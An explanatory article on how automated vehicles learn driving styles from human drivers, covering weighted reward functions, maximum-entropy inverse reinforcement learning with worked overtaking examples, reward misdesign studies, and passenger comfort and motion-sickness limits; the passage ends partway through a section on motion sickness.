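# Learning driving styles and preferences for automated vehicles

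## Driving style as a set of trade-offs

An automated car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake, with or without a supervising driver. Traffic law and physics only partly determine how it should drive. It must still choose how long to stay behind a tractor, how small a gap to merge into and how hard to brake for a light that has just turned yellow. Human drivers make these choices differently, and engineers have tried for decades to learn them from people instead of writing the rules by hand. An early attempt was ALVINN, a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau trained at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s to drive a vehicle from camera images. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) count it among the best-known early successes of learning from human example.

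Later research aims to do more than keep the car on the road. Researchers try to learn what occupants want from a drive and what nearby drivers want, since a car that misjudges other drivers will either cut them off or wait far too long. Both efforts usually treat a driving style as a set of trade-offs, such as how many seconds of delay a person would accept for a given amount of extra room or a smoother ride.

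### Many safe motions, one choice

A planner is the software that selects the car's next few seconds of motion. Many planners work by sampling, and *RACP* (2024), a paper on planning when other drivers' intentions are uncertain, describes the usual method. The planner generates candidate motions that cover different maneuvers, such as holding speed, accelerating, yielding, changing lane or nudging sideways. It discards those that the car could not physically follow or that would hit something, computes a cost for each of the rest, and executes the one with the lowest cost.

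Many candidates remain after the discarding step. In a test of road geometry, *Waypoints Matter* (Barbera, Artuñedo and Villagra, 2026) allowed a planner up to 4,000 candidates per request on five road maps. With evenly spaced target points along the road, between 400 and 711 candidates were valid on average, depending on the spacing. *AlpaSafe* (Wang, Guo and Shi, 2026) came closer to testing traffic. It had a trained driving model propose eight motions at each of three moments in 525 simulated scenes, then ran all 12,600 proposals in the simulator. The car caused a collision in 289 of them and left the road in 496, so about 94% did neither. Those proposals came from a model that could already drive, so the figure is weak evidence about arbitrary motions, but a planner in use picks from candidates of roughly this kind.

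People agree much more about which drives are unacceptable than about which acceptable drive is better. Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, showed 21 participants pairs of short overhead animations and asked which drive was preferable. Nobody picked the drive that hit a car or the one that used the walkway. In two pairs where both drives were safe but ended at different distances from the target, the vote was 15 to 6. Some of the minority may have preferred a simple straight path to a lane change that got the car further. The study is small, and oddly, 7 of 20 people chose a drive that hit a cyclist, probably because the cyclist was hard to make out in the simplified drawing.

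### What style consists of

Driving style is the stable way a driver trades off speed, closeness to other vehicles, smoothness and obeying traffic rules. In *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style*, Itkonen, Pekkanen and colleagues (2017) adopt a definition from traffic psychology that treats style as a habitual way of driving, and they distinguish it from skill. They therefore exclude panic reactions to sudden emergencies.

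Researchers compare driving styles using features, which are measurable properties of a stretch of driving. Two common features are headway and jerk. Headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead, in metres or in seconds of travel; at 80 km/h, two seconds is about 44 metres. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and people feel it as a jolt. Going from coasting to braking at 3 m/s² in half a second produces a jerk of 6 m/s³, while taking three seconds reduces it to 1 m/s³.

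Itkonen and colleagues found that drivers trade a short headway against smooth driving. In a simulator, 15 people followed a lead car that switched between 10, 30, 50 and 80 km/h, keeping whatever gap felt appropriate. Each drove about 30 km using only the pedals. Some stayed close and had to match every speed change sharply, while others kept a longer gap and smoothed the changes out. A driver's average headway explained 68% of the variance between drivers in average jerk, and a single factor accounted for 91% of the variation in headway, acceleration and jerk together. The 91% is somewhat inflated because acceleration and jerk were nearly the same measurement in this task (each explained 92% of the variance in the other). The participants also felt no real acceleration, which could well change how hard people are willing to brake.

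Everyday labels are shorthand for positions on such features. According to *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025), most research sorts driving into defensive, normal and aggressive. "Aggressive" usually means short headway, high speed, strong acceleration and abrupt lane changes into small gaps. "Defensive" means long headway and gentle inputs. "Cautious" and "conservative" are similar to "defensive" but also imply low speed and a readiness to yield, though writers use all three words loosely. In a motorway simulation in *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (2026), lane changes took longer and sideways acceleration fell as the style moved from aggressive to conservative. Itkonen and colleagues use "intensive" instead of "aggressive" because a driver can follow closely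 without being angry.

Some researchers reduce these trade-offs to one number. *TGLD* (2025), a framework for lane-change decisions, measures safety by headway and comfort by jerk, but sets a single style factor to 0.7 for aggressive drivers, 0.5 for normal ones and 0.3 for defensive ones. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise places each user on one continuous scale. A single scale is convenient, and the car-following result gives it some support, but only for following a car in a straight line. Psychologists who study style by questionnaire find several dimensions. The Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory, which *DISC* (2025) uses to label participants in a virtual-reality study, gives each person eight scores, including separate ones for anxious and risky driving.

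*StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) labeled nearly 30,000 recorded driving clips using a mixture of rules, a vision-language model and human checks. It marked 10.8% of lane-following clips as aggressive, compared with 32.4% of lane changes, 37.3% of clips on internal roads such as hotel and hospital driveways, and none of those in car parks. Aggressive drivers are unlikely to be concentrated on internal roads, so the labels probably reflect the situation as well as the driver. If so, one clip is weak evidence of a stable habit.

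### Putting prices on features

A reward function is a score for a stretch of driving, higher for better; a cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed. The simplest useful version is a weighted sum of features:

R = w·f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Each f is a feature and each w is the weight a particular person puts on it. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this linear form as a standard one. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, uses it to model human drivers, with features such as the distance to the road's edge, to the lane boundaries and to other cars. An automated car can also use this form to choose its own motion. *Barrier-Enhanced Parallel Homotopic Trajectory Optimization for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2024) ranks candidate motions by a weighted sum of costs, using average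 jerk as the cost for discomfort.

A reward function is different from a policy, which is a rule or trained network that maps what the car observes to what it does. Osa and colleagues use this distinction to divide learning from human example into copying the behavior directly and trying to recover the objective behind it. Arora and Doshi argue for recovering the objective because small changes in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while a reward function can still be used to rank the new options.

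People do not pick the highest-scoring option every time. The usual fix is to assume noisily rational choice, meaning that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(option i) = exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options. If there are only two options and they score the same, each has a probability of 50%. If one is ahead by 1 point, its probability is 73%, and if it is ahead by 3 points, its probability is 95%. The formula therefore makes big mistakes rare and choices between options with similar scores nearly random, which is about what one would want from a model of people.

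Suppose a driver comes up behind a slow truck on a two-lane road. Overtaking now causes no delay but brings the car near the truck and the oncoming traffic, which adds 1.2 units of closeness on an arbitrary scale. Waiting for a clear stretch adds 6 seconds of delay and no closeness. Delay and closeness are both bad, so their weights enter with a minus sign. A cautious driver has weights of 0.2 per second of delay and 2 per unit of closeness. A hurried driver has weights of 0.5 and 1.

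| | Delay | Closeness | Reward for the cautious driver | Reward for the hurried driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 0 s | 1.2 | −2.4 | −1.2 |
| Wait | 6 s | 0 | −1.2 | −3.0 |
| Probability of overtaking | | | 23% | 86% |

For the cautious driver the calculation is exp(−2.4) / (exp(−2.4) + exp(−1.2)), or about 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.30), which gives 23%. The exchange rates explain why the two drivers differ. The cautious driver would accept 10 seconds of delay to avoid one unit of closeness, so the closeness this maneuver adds is as bad as a 12-second delay, and the maneuver saves only 6 seconds. The hurried driver would accept just 2 seconds per unit, so the same closeness is only as bad as a 2.4-second delay, which is less than the 6 seconds saved. The two drivers weigh closeness against time differently, and neither is a bad driver by these numbers.

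The overall size of the weights matters too. Doubling both of the cautious driver's weights doesn't change the exchange rate, but it lowers the chance of overtaking from 23% to 8%, because the larger gap in reward makes the choice more consistent. The weights therefore reflect both what a person prefers and how reliably they act on it. Fitting weights to recorded driving also has to deal with ambiguity, because many sets of weights fit the same behavior. For example, a driver with weights of 1 and 6 would also overtake 23% of the time.

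The formula's probabilities depend partly on how the engineer drew up the list of candidate maneuvers, which matters for planners with long lists of similar candidates. If the list includes the overtaking maneuver twice, with a trivial difference in steering, the cautious driver's chance of overtaking rises to 38%, although nothing on the road has changed.

A plain weighted sum also cannot rule out any behavior outright. If waiting delayed the hurried driver by a full minute, the sum would justify 30 units of closeness, however frightening that might be. Engineers avoid this in several ways. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) at the automated-driving company Motional pass 50 to 150 candidate motions through a safety filter and use the learned reward to score only those that remain. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving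 world models* (2026) multiplies the credit for progress and comfort by a safety term, so a predicted collision reduces that credit; a separate time margin distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable pass. Pohl and colleagues rank by safety first and use distance and path length only to break ties. Their ordering matched 84.9% of participants' votes, against 65.1% for an equally weighted sum, but none of their pairs required a choice between safety and progress, and an ordering that put distance to the target first did just as well.

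A reward can only trade off what its features measure, so the features need as much care as the weights. Phan-Minh and colleagues removed features from their reward one at a time and tested the planner against replayed traffic. Removing time-to-collision (the seconds left before a predicted crash) raised their collision measure from 0.001 to 0.055 and their tailgating measure from 0.015 to 0.070. The replayed cars could not react to the automated car, so both measures might have been lower in real traffic.

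### Whose preferences, and how anyone can tell

Several people have a stake in how the car passes that truck. The driver, if there is one, supervises the car and may have to take over. A passenger feels the jolt and the delay but can't control the car. The oncoming driver is exposed to the close pass but saves no time. The closeness weight should therefore reflect more than the preferences of the person in the car, since a driving style that suits the owner can annoy others. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), participants encountered both human-driven and automated cars, and several found some vehicles assertive or hard to read; one called the automated ones "aggressive, reckless".

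The same person may want a different driving style as a passenger than as a driver. Much work on personalization assumes that drivers want the car to drive as they do. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about this, and that some found people want the car to drive more defensively than they do.

The evidence comes in four main kinds:

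- Demonstrations are recordings of a person driving. Phan-Minh and colleagues used about 556 hours of them from Las Vegas. They show what the person did, though not which alternatives that person noticed.
- Comparisons ask a person which of two or more drives they prefer. *Toward better drivability* uses them to study how electric cars should pick up speed, and analyzes the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the noisily rational formula for two options.
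- Takeovers are moments when the human driver overrides the automated car. They bear on what the person wants from the automated system rather than on how they drive themselves.
- The observed motion of others is often all the car has for strangers. Arora and Doshi's example is a car on a freeway ramp that models the driver it must merge ahead of or behind.

### Driving by a reward, predicting with it, judging with it

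Researchers put learned rewards to quite different uses, and a reward that suits one can be wrong for another.

The car's planner can use a driver's weights to score its candidate plans and execute the best one, as Motional's car did on the Las Vegas Strip. Such a planner does not reproduce the person's variability. With the cautious driver's weights, it always waits behind the truck, because waiting scores −1.2 and overtaking scores −2.4, while a human with those weights would overtake about one time in four. This consistency is presumably an improvement for most passengers.

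The car can also use a learned reward to predict what other drivers will do. Sadigh's planner uses one to anticipate a human driver's response while it plans its own motion. Variability matters a great deal here. If the cautious driver is in the car ahead and has a 23% chance of overtaking, a planner that assumes they will not overtake will be wrong almost a quarter of the time. A reward used for prediction should also include the person's bad habits, such as tailgating. Predicting that a driver will tailgate doesn't mean the automated car should do so too.

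Finally, engineers can use a reward to score a finished drive. Hao and colleagues set different standards for different styles. A predicted collision must be at least 0.8 seconds away for a drive to pass as aggressive, 1.0 second for normal and 1.2 seconds for conservative, so a drive with a margin of 0.9 seconds can pass only as aggressive. The limits on acceleration and jerk also loosen or tighten by 20% depending on the style. Progress is scored against what a human did in the same scene. If the human covered 20 metres in four seconds, a car that covers 17.5 or 22.5 metres loses 0.3 points out of 1. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) provides a dataset called Person2Drive and a system for scoring how well a car matches an individual's style. Such scores measure fit to a chosen style, not whether the style is a good one. And if engineers score a car with the same reward it drives by, a high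 score mostly confirms that the planner can optimize that reward.

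## Recovering a driver's reward from recorded driving

Many engineers set the weights in a reward function by hand. They guess the weights, watch how the car drives and adjust them until the driving looks right. According to *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, this is tedious for the expert, and the result typically performs poorly and doesn't carry over to new settings.

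Hand-set weights can also be badly wrong without anyone noticing. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, in which a policy improves by trial and error against a reward. They were able to compare the scores of two simple cases under nine of the reward functions. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that never leaves its parking space.

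This mistake is easy to make. Suppose a designer awards 1 point for each percent of the route completed and subtracts 10 for a crash. Crashing halfway scores 40, while staying parked scores 0. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the crash's score to −50, which correctly ranks it below staying parked. But a completed trip scores 100, so driving still has a higher average score than staying parked if just over one trip in three is completed. For driving to score higher only when fewer than one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash, the penalty would have to be about 10 million points.

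Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published rewards. Even the strictest allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. This is somewhat less alarming than it sounds, because one of the nine came from a racing game, and a small crash penalty can be useful early in training, when a large one might teach the policy never to move. Knox and colleagues think designers should handle that problem with temporary extra rewards, kept separate from the reward that defines good driving.

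All eight teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error until their algorithm learned to drive acceptably. This fits the reward to one algorithm and one set of test scenes, and its effects with other algorithms or scenes are unknown. Thirteen of the 19 publications reviewed also rewarded habits, such as keeping to the center of the lane or not changing lanes, instead of outcomes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

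### Matching a driver's averages

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from recordings of a person driving and looks for a reward function that the driving roughly maximizes. One of its central ideas, from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), is to match the driver's average features. If the reward is a weighted sum of features such as delay, closeness and jerk, then two ways of driving with the same feature averages earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. A car that matches the driver's averages therefore does as well as the driver by the driver's own standards, even if nobody knows the weights. This works only if the features include everything the driver cares about.

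Many different probability distributions over motions can match the driver's average features. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out distribution that still matches those averages. It has the same form as the noisily rational choice formula. *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard, 2015) used this method to learn individual driving styles, and much of the later work builds on that paper.

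Fitting the weights takes four steps:

1. For each recorded moment, generate a list of motions the car could have made from there and compute the features of each.
2. Use the current weights to give each motion a probability, then compute the average features that those probabilities imply.
3. Subtract these expected features from the features of what the driver actually did.
4. Move each weight by a small multiple of the difference and return to step 2.

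Written as a formula, the update is

w ← w + α (f_observed − f_expected), where f_expected = Σᵢ P(option i) fᵢ

and α is the step size. The rule comes from maximizing the probability of the recorded driving. The logarithm of the probability of option i is w·fᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(w·fⱼ). Its slope with respect to the weights is fᵢ minus the probability-weighted average of all the features, which is the difference in step 3. With a fixed list of options and a weighted-sum reward, the search can't get stuck on a false peak.

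In the slow truck example, overtaking adds 1.2 units of closeness and waiting adds 6 seconds of delay. Suppose a recorded driver overtakes 7 times in 10, and the fitting starts from the cautious driver's weights of 0.2 for delay and 2 for closeness, which predict overtaking 23% of the time.

| | Observed average | Expected average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1.8 s | 4.61 s | −2.81 |
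| Closeness | 0.84 | 0.28 | +0.56 |

The driver accepts less delay and more closeness than the weights predict. With a step size of 0.05, the first update raises the weight penalizing delay from 0.2 to about 0.34 and lowers the weight penalizing closeness from 2 to about 1.97. The predicted chance of overtaking rises from 23% to 42%, then to 55% after a second step and 62% after a third. It then slowly approaches 70%, where the observed and expected averages agree and the weights stop changing, at about 0.53 for delay and 1.93 for closeness.

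### Different weights, same record

If the fitting starts from the hurried driver's weights of 0.5 and 1, it stops at about 0.35 and 1.03. These weights fit the recordings just as well. The chance of overtaking depends only on how much better overtaking scores than waiting, and a 70% chance requires a difference of about 0.85. Every pair of weights that satisfies

6·w_delay − 1.2·w_closeness = 0.85

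therefore fits equally well, and further recordings of the same choice would not help.

This is harmless until the road changes. Suppose the driver comes up behind a truck on a narrower road, where overtaking adds 2 units of closeness and waiting still adds 6 seconds.

| Delay weight | Closeness weight | Chance of overtaking, original road | Chance of overtaking, narrower road |
|---|---|---|---|
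| 0.14 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.34 | 1 | 70% | 51% |
| 0.54 | 2 | 70% | 32% |
| 0.94 | 4 | 70% | 9% |

A driver with the weights in the top row doesn't mind closeness at all and one with the weights in the bottom row would nearly always wait, but the two look identical on the original road.

More varied recordings narrow down the possible weights. If the driver also met the narrower road and overtook there 32% of the time, only a delay weight of 0.54 and a closeness weight of 2 would fit the driving on both roads. Variety helps less with features that rise and fall together. Acceleration and jerk were nearly the same measurement in Itkonen and colleagues' car-following experiment, so shifting weight from one to the other would probably fit similar driving almost as well.

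Researchers often add a small penalty on large weights, which makes the answer unique but not necessarily correct. Huang, Wu and Lv penalize the squares of the weights in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Applied lightly to the recordings from the original road, their penalty would give weights of about 0.14 for delay and −0.03 for closeness, which describe a driver who slightly enjoys being close to trucks. Wu, Sun and colleagues penalize the absolute values of the weights in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020), which would give a closeness weight of zero. Both teams fit many different scenes at once, so their data constrain the weights much more than the example with one truck does, but the penalty still determines whatever the data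 do not.

Even if an observer knows exactly how a person behaves, a set of possible rewards remains. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) start from this known result in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* and compare three ways of acting on such a set in a new setting. The narrower road can serve as that setting here, with the four rows of the table as the possible rewards.

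- A best-case method picks any reward that fits and acts on it. If it happens to pick the top row, the car overtakes.
- A worst-case method minimizes the most the car could lose. Overtaking would lose 2.35 points if the bottom row were correct, and waiting would lose only 0.85 if the top row were, so the car waits.
- An average method minimizes the expected loss. If all four rows are equally likely, waiting is better by 0.55 points on average, so the car waits here too.

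As a shortcut for the average method, the car can average the four sets of weights and plan once with the result, which gives the same answer. Lazzati and Metelli prove a general version of this and derive a formula for the average reward.

The hard part is deciding how much weight to give each possible reward. A popular choice is to treat all rewards within fixed bounds as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this favors some behaviors over others before anyone has observed the driver, and they propose weightings that avoid the bias. These weightings seem right if one knows nothing about the driver. They may be too cautious for road traffic, since an engineer knows that drivers who dislike being near a truck are far more common than drivers who enjoy it. The experiments are numerical simulations, so they do not show whether the average reward would predict a real driver well.

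### Covering the possible motions

The truck driver had two options, but a real driver can steer and brake in infinitely many ways. The sum in the formula then becomes an integral that researchers can't compute exactly, so they have tried several approximations.

Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard used only the single best motion under the current weights. This is slow, because the program has to search for that motion again after every update, and it leaves out other things a driver might reasonably have done. Levine and Koltun, in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012), approximated the reward close to the recorded motion with a quadratic function, which makes the integral solvable. Their method assumes that no small variation on the driver's motion would have been much better. It is little help in judging whether the driver should have waited instead of overtaking,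 because waiting is not a small variation.

Sampling retains such alternatives. Wu and colleagues generate paths around obstacles, smooth them so a car can follow them, and then add speed profiles. They include profiles for yielding and for going first where two cars' routes cross. The program generates these trajectories once and reuses them in every round of fitting.

One study compared sampling with three other methods on recorded traffic at two American roundabouts. The training data were 80 drives without interaction and 150 pairs of vehicles in which one was merging. The study then tested the merging models on roads with different layouts. Errors are average distances from the driver's actual path.

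| Method | Driving alone | Merging | Merging on a new layout | Training time for merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.21 m | 0.066 m | 0.072 m | 5 minutes |
| Quadratic approximation | 0.23 m | 0.14 m | 0.16 m | 90 minutes |
| Single best motion | 0.29 m | 0.14 m | 0.17 m | 21 hours |
| Neural-network reward | 3.73 m | 1.53 m | 4.69 m | 30 minutes |

Sampling was the most accurate method in every column and by far the fastest to train. The errors were very small, but the candidate motions shared the start and goal of the recorded drive, which left much less to predict. The neural network learned its own features instead of using hand-written ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that it had too little data, which is likely with so few drives, so the comparison doesn't show how well a network could do with thousands of hours of driving.

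Near-duplicates in a sampled list of candidates inflate a maneuver's probability, as happened when overtaking was listed twice. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues sort the candidates into bins by their features and resample so that each bin holds roughly the same number. This made the recorded drives more probable under the learned reward, both for cars driving alone and for cars merging. It also reduced the average error from 0.26 to 0.21 metres for cars driving alone, but made no clear difference to the error for merging.

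A planner that works by sampling can supply the list of candidates itself. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, built IRL into a planner for a Volkswagen prototype that considered about 4,000 candidates in each planning cycle. They treated the candidates close to what the human driver had done as the demonstration, and left out cycles where no candidate was close enough. The program then learned weights for 12 features, including acceleration, jerk, distance from the lane center and distance from the curb.

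On a test route, the learned weights reduced the planner's average distance from the human driver's motion by 73% on straight road and 43% on curves, compared with random weights. When learning started from weights that an expert had tuned by hand, the reductions were 22% and 4%. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that learned rewards outperform manual tuning, but the evidence for that is fairly thin. The expert had tuned one set of weights for general driving, while the program learned separate sets for straights and curves and still gained very little on curves. They had also switched off object recognition and recorded only static scenes, so the result doesn't cover following or overtaking other vehicles. It does show that a program can replace much of the hand tuning, since learning brought the planner much closer to the human's driving even from random weights.

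### One driver's weights or everyone's

An engineer can fit one set of weights to all drivers or a separate set to each driver. Huang and colleagues compared the two using recordings of morning traffic on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. They selected 100 vehicles at random, half of which changed lanes. For each five-second clip, they generated about 30 candidate motions by combining different target speeds with staying in the lane, moving left or moving right. The features covered speed, acceleration, jerk, headway in front and behind, collisions, and how hard the motion would make other drivers brake.

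Weights fitted to an individual driver can make that driver's choices easier to interpret. One driver's weights were higher for speed than for a smooth ride, and they also penalized slowing other people down. The model gave a nearly 75% probability that this driver would overtake on the right, where no one would have to brake, and the driver did. Another driver's weight was highest for comfort, and the model gave an 88% probability that this driver would stay in the lane even though the left lane was faster.

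Prediction error was the distance after five seconds between the driver's real position and the nearest of the model's three most probable motions. It averaged 2.07 metres with individual weights and 2.68 metres with shared ones. Two standard traffic-simulation formulas, one for following and one for changing lanes, together gave an average error of 4.50 metres, and assuming that the car kept its speed gave 4.99 metres. These baselines made only one prediction each, so the comparison favours the learned rewards. Individual and shared weights were both scored on three predictions, and the difference between them was statistically significant.

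It is less clear that the difference reflects a lasting personal style. Each vehicle was in view for only 50 to 70 seconds, and Huang and colleagues cut that into 50 five-second clips, which must overlap heavily. They randomly assigned 35 clips to training and 15 to testing, so nearly every test clip would share some seconds with a training clip from the same car. The shared weights came from 150 clips of 20 vehicles and had no such advantage for most of the cars. Some of the 0.6-metre improvement may therefore come from fitting and testing each car's weights on the same minute of traffic. Fitting the weights on one day and testing them on another would be a much better test of style.

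An automated car would also have less information than the model had in the main test. There, the other cars followed their recorded paths unless the candidate motion got in their way, so the model effectively had much of their future movement in advance. When Huang and colleagues replaced the recordings with forecasts, the error with individual weights rose to 2.32 metres, while the error with shared weights barely changed, at 2.72 metres. Individual weights kept about two-thirds of their advantage. They depend more on accurate forecasts, probably because many drivers' largest weights are on the gaps to other cars.

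The comfort weights are especially doubtful. The recorded positions were too noisy to compare with the smooth candidate motions, so the researchers replaced each human motion with a smooth curve that had the same start and a matching end. The jerk in the data therefore comes mostly from that curve. A car that used these weights to decide how gently to brake would be relying on very little evidence about how the driver used the pedals.

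Huang and colleagues add that their rewards only score candidate motions from their own generator. They do not claim that a policy could learn to drive by reinforcement learning on such a reward, which would let the policy produce motions that the generator never does.

### Choosing the features and the limits

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, IRL learns the weights, but a person still has to choose the features. *On the Suitability of Cost Functions for Explaining and Imitating Human Driving Behavior* (Naumann, Sun et al., 2020) is about that choice. Later experiments give some idea of how much the choice matters.

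When Huang and colleagues removed the feature for making others brake, the error rose from 2.68 to 3.41 metres with shared weights, but only from 2.07 to 2.20 metres with individual weights. Drivers seem to avoid motions that force others to slow down. This could be courtesy, but making someone brake hard is also dangerous, so the feature may partly capture a risk that the headway features miss.

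Fitted weights are a weaker guide to what people care about. Wu and colleagues found the largest weight on forward acceleration, both for cars driving alone and for merging cars. Relative to that weight, the weight on jerk was 0.36 for cars driving alone and 0.007 for merging cars. They infer that drivers pay less attention to jerk when they interact with others. This is plausible, but jerk depends on acceleration, so the fit could have moved weight between the two. They also divided each feature by its largest value in the data, so the size of each weight depends on the most extreme value recorded.

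Ordinary traffic data include hardly any crashes, so a large crash penalty fits them about as well as an enormous one. If a driver never chooses a motion that crashes, each round of fitting raises the penalty a little, until training ends or a penalty on large weights stops the increase. In three studies, engineers set safety limits and the program learned a driving style within them. Because the data contain so little evidence about the crash weight, Huang and colleagues set it to −10 by hand and found that this predicted drivers better than learning it. Wu and colleagues kept only collision-free paths on their list. Rosbach and colleagues had the planner enforce its safety constraints separately from the reward.

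Learned rewards can therefore fail in the same way that Knox and colleagues found hand-written ones do. The researchers note that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the correct one, and they recommend running the same checks on learned rewards. Comparing the rewards for a crash and a parked car is easy, and it tests the part of the reward that demonstrations determine least.

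A program could also try to learn limits from what drivers never do. Suppose the fitted weights imply that a driver will cross a solid line to overtake 20% of the time, but the driver has 30 chances and never does. If the weights were right, the probability of that would be about 0.1%, so the driver is probably obeying a rule that the reward leaves out. The recordings alone can't show which rule. The driver might never cross solid lines, or might know about a hidden driveway on that stretch.

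A weighted sum can't rule anything out, so any firm limit has to be separate from the reward. In Lazzati and Metelli's formulation, the reward comes from the demonstrations, and the planner must also keep the expected total of a second quantity within a fixed limit. For the truck, that quantity could be closeness, with a limit that applies however late the car is running, though the engineer still has to choose it.

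## What passengers find comfortable, and whether they want their own style

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the trade-offs a person makes while driving, but in an automated car that person spends much of the trip as a passenger. An engineer choosing comfort weights therefore needs to know what makes a ride uncomfortable for a passenger. Researchers mostly attribute discomfort to strong acceleration, slow swaying that causes motion sickness, closeness to other vehicles, and unexpected motion.

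### Acceleration and jerk

In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) tested 23 university staff and students to find comfort limits. Participants sat with their eyes closed in the front half of a Toyota Yaris, mounted on a moving platform, through 136 short pulses of motion in four directions. They scored the discomfort of each pulse against a reference pulse worth 100, and afterwards wrote down which scores they would call "excellent", "so-so", "terrible" and so on.

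The table gives the highest peak acceleration, in m/s², to which a typical participant still gave each label. The typical participant rated any peak higher than the value in the last row "terrible".

| Label | Forward | Backward | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
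| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

People tolerated sideways motion least, which limits how fast a car can take a curve. Sideways acceleration is the square of the speed divided by the curve's radius, so on a 150-metre-radius curve the car must stay below about 44 km/h to rate "so-so" or better. By comparison, the international standard for adaptive cruise control, ISO 22179, allows braking at 3.5 to 5 m/s², depending on speed. De Winkel and colleagues point out that the standard gives no empirical basis for these values.

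Surprisingly, participants on average found pulses with higher jerk slightly more comfortable, although 6 of the 23 clearly felt the opposite. This is probably because jerkier pulses were also shorter. For a smooth pulse with peak acceleration A and duration T, the peak jerk is 2πA/T. A pulse that peaks at 1.1 m/s² lasts 1.7 seconds if its peak jerk is 4 m/s³, but only 0.9 seconds if its peak jerk is 8 m/s³. Some participants said that the briefest pulses were over too soon to bother them.

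All the pulses were brief compared with real driving. The platform could move only half a metre in either direction, at up to 0.81 m/s, whereas braking from 50 km/h to a stop takes 11 seconds even at 1.23 m/s². The experiment is therefore good evidence about jolts but much weaker evidence about long, steady braking.

Published jerk limits also vary. de Winkel and colleagues cite a 1976 survey of public transport, according to which jerks above 2.94 m/s³ are unlikely to be acceptable, and a Swedish rail study in which a fifth of passengers reported discomfort at 0.42 m/s³. When the rail researcher used a different noise filter on the same kind of data, the figure rose from 0.42 to 1.18 m/s³. An engineer who adopts a published jerk limit should therefore use the same filter. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets its jerk limit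 at 0.9 m/s³. *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* (2025) uses 1 m/s³ for jerk and 1.25 m/s² for acceleration.

Reward functions usually penalize acceleration and jerk. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) has a separate penalty for each, between −1 and 0. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) calculates at each step which controls would keep acceleration and jerk within set bounds, and lets the policy choose only from those. It has a normal profile with thresholds for seated occupants and an aggressive profile that reflects the extremes of human driving.

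Hard bounds guarantee that the car stays within the set limits, but that guarantee is only as useful as the limits are accurate. The bounds would also need an exception for emergencies, because a car that never braked harder than 1.25 m/s² would need 77 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

### Motion sickness

A ride can stay within all of these limits and still make people sick. Car sickness comes mainly from slow horizontal oscillation, below about 0.5 cycles per second, according to the review *Moving in a Moving World*. Repeated speeding up and slowing down seems to contribute about as much as swaying from side to side. Cars bounce up and down too fast for the bouncing to have much effect, so the driver and the road matter more than the suspension. *Changes in Electroencephalography Activity of Sensory Areas Linked to Car Sickness* describes early laboratory work on vertical rather than horizontal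 motion, which found the worst range to be 0.16 to 0.20 cycles per second, or one cycle every five or six seconds.

Suppose an automated car in slow traffic speeds up and slows down once every five seconds, with a peak acceleration of 0.5 m/s². Its peak jerk is only 0.63 m/s³, which is within both 2025 limits. De Winkel and colleagues' participants would probably have called a single cycle "good", but half an hour of this motion could be miserable.

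Researchers measure sickness with questionnaires and bodily signals, and they estimate it from the car's motion with the motion sickness dose value:

MSDV = √( ∫ a_w(t)² dt )

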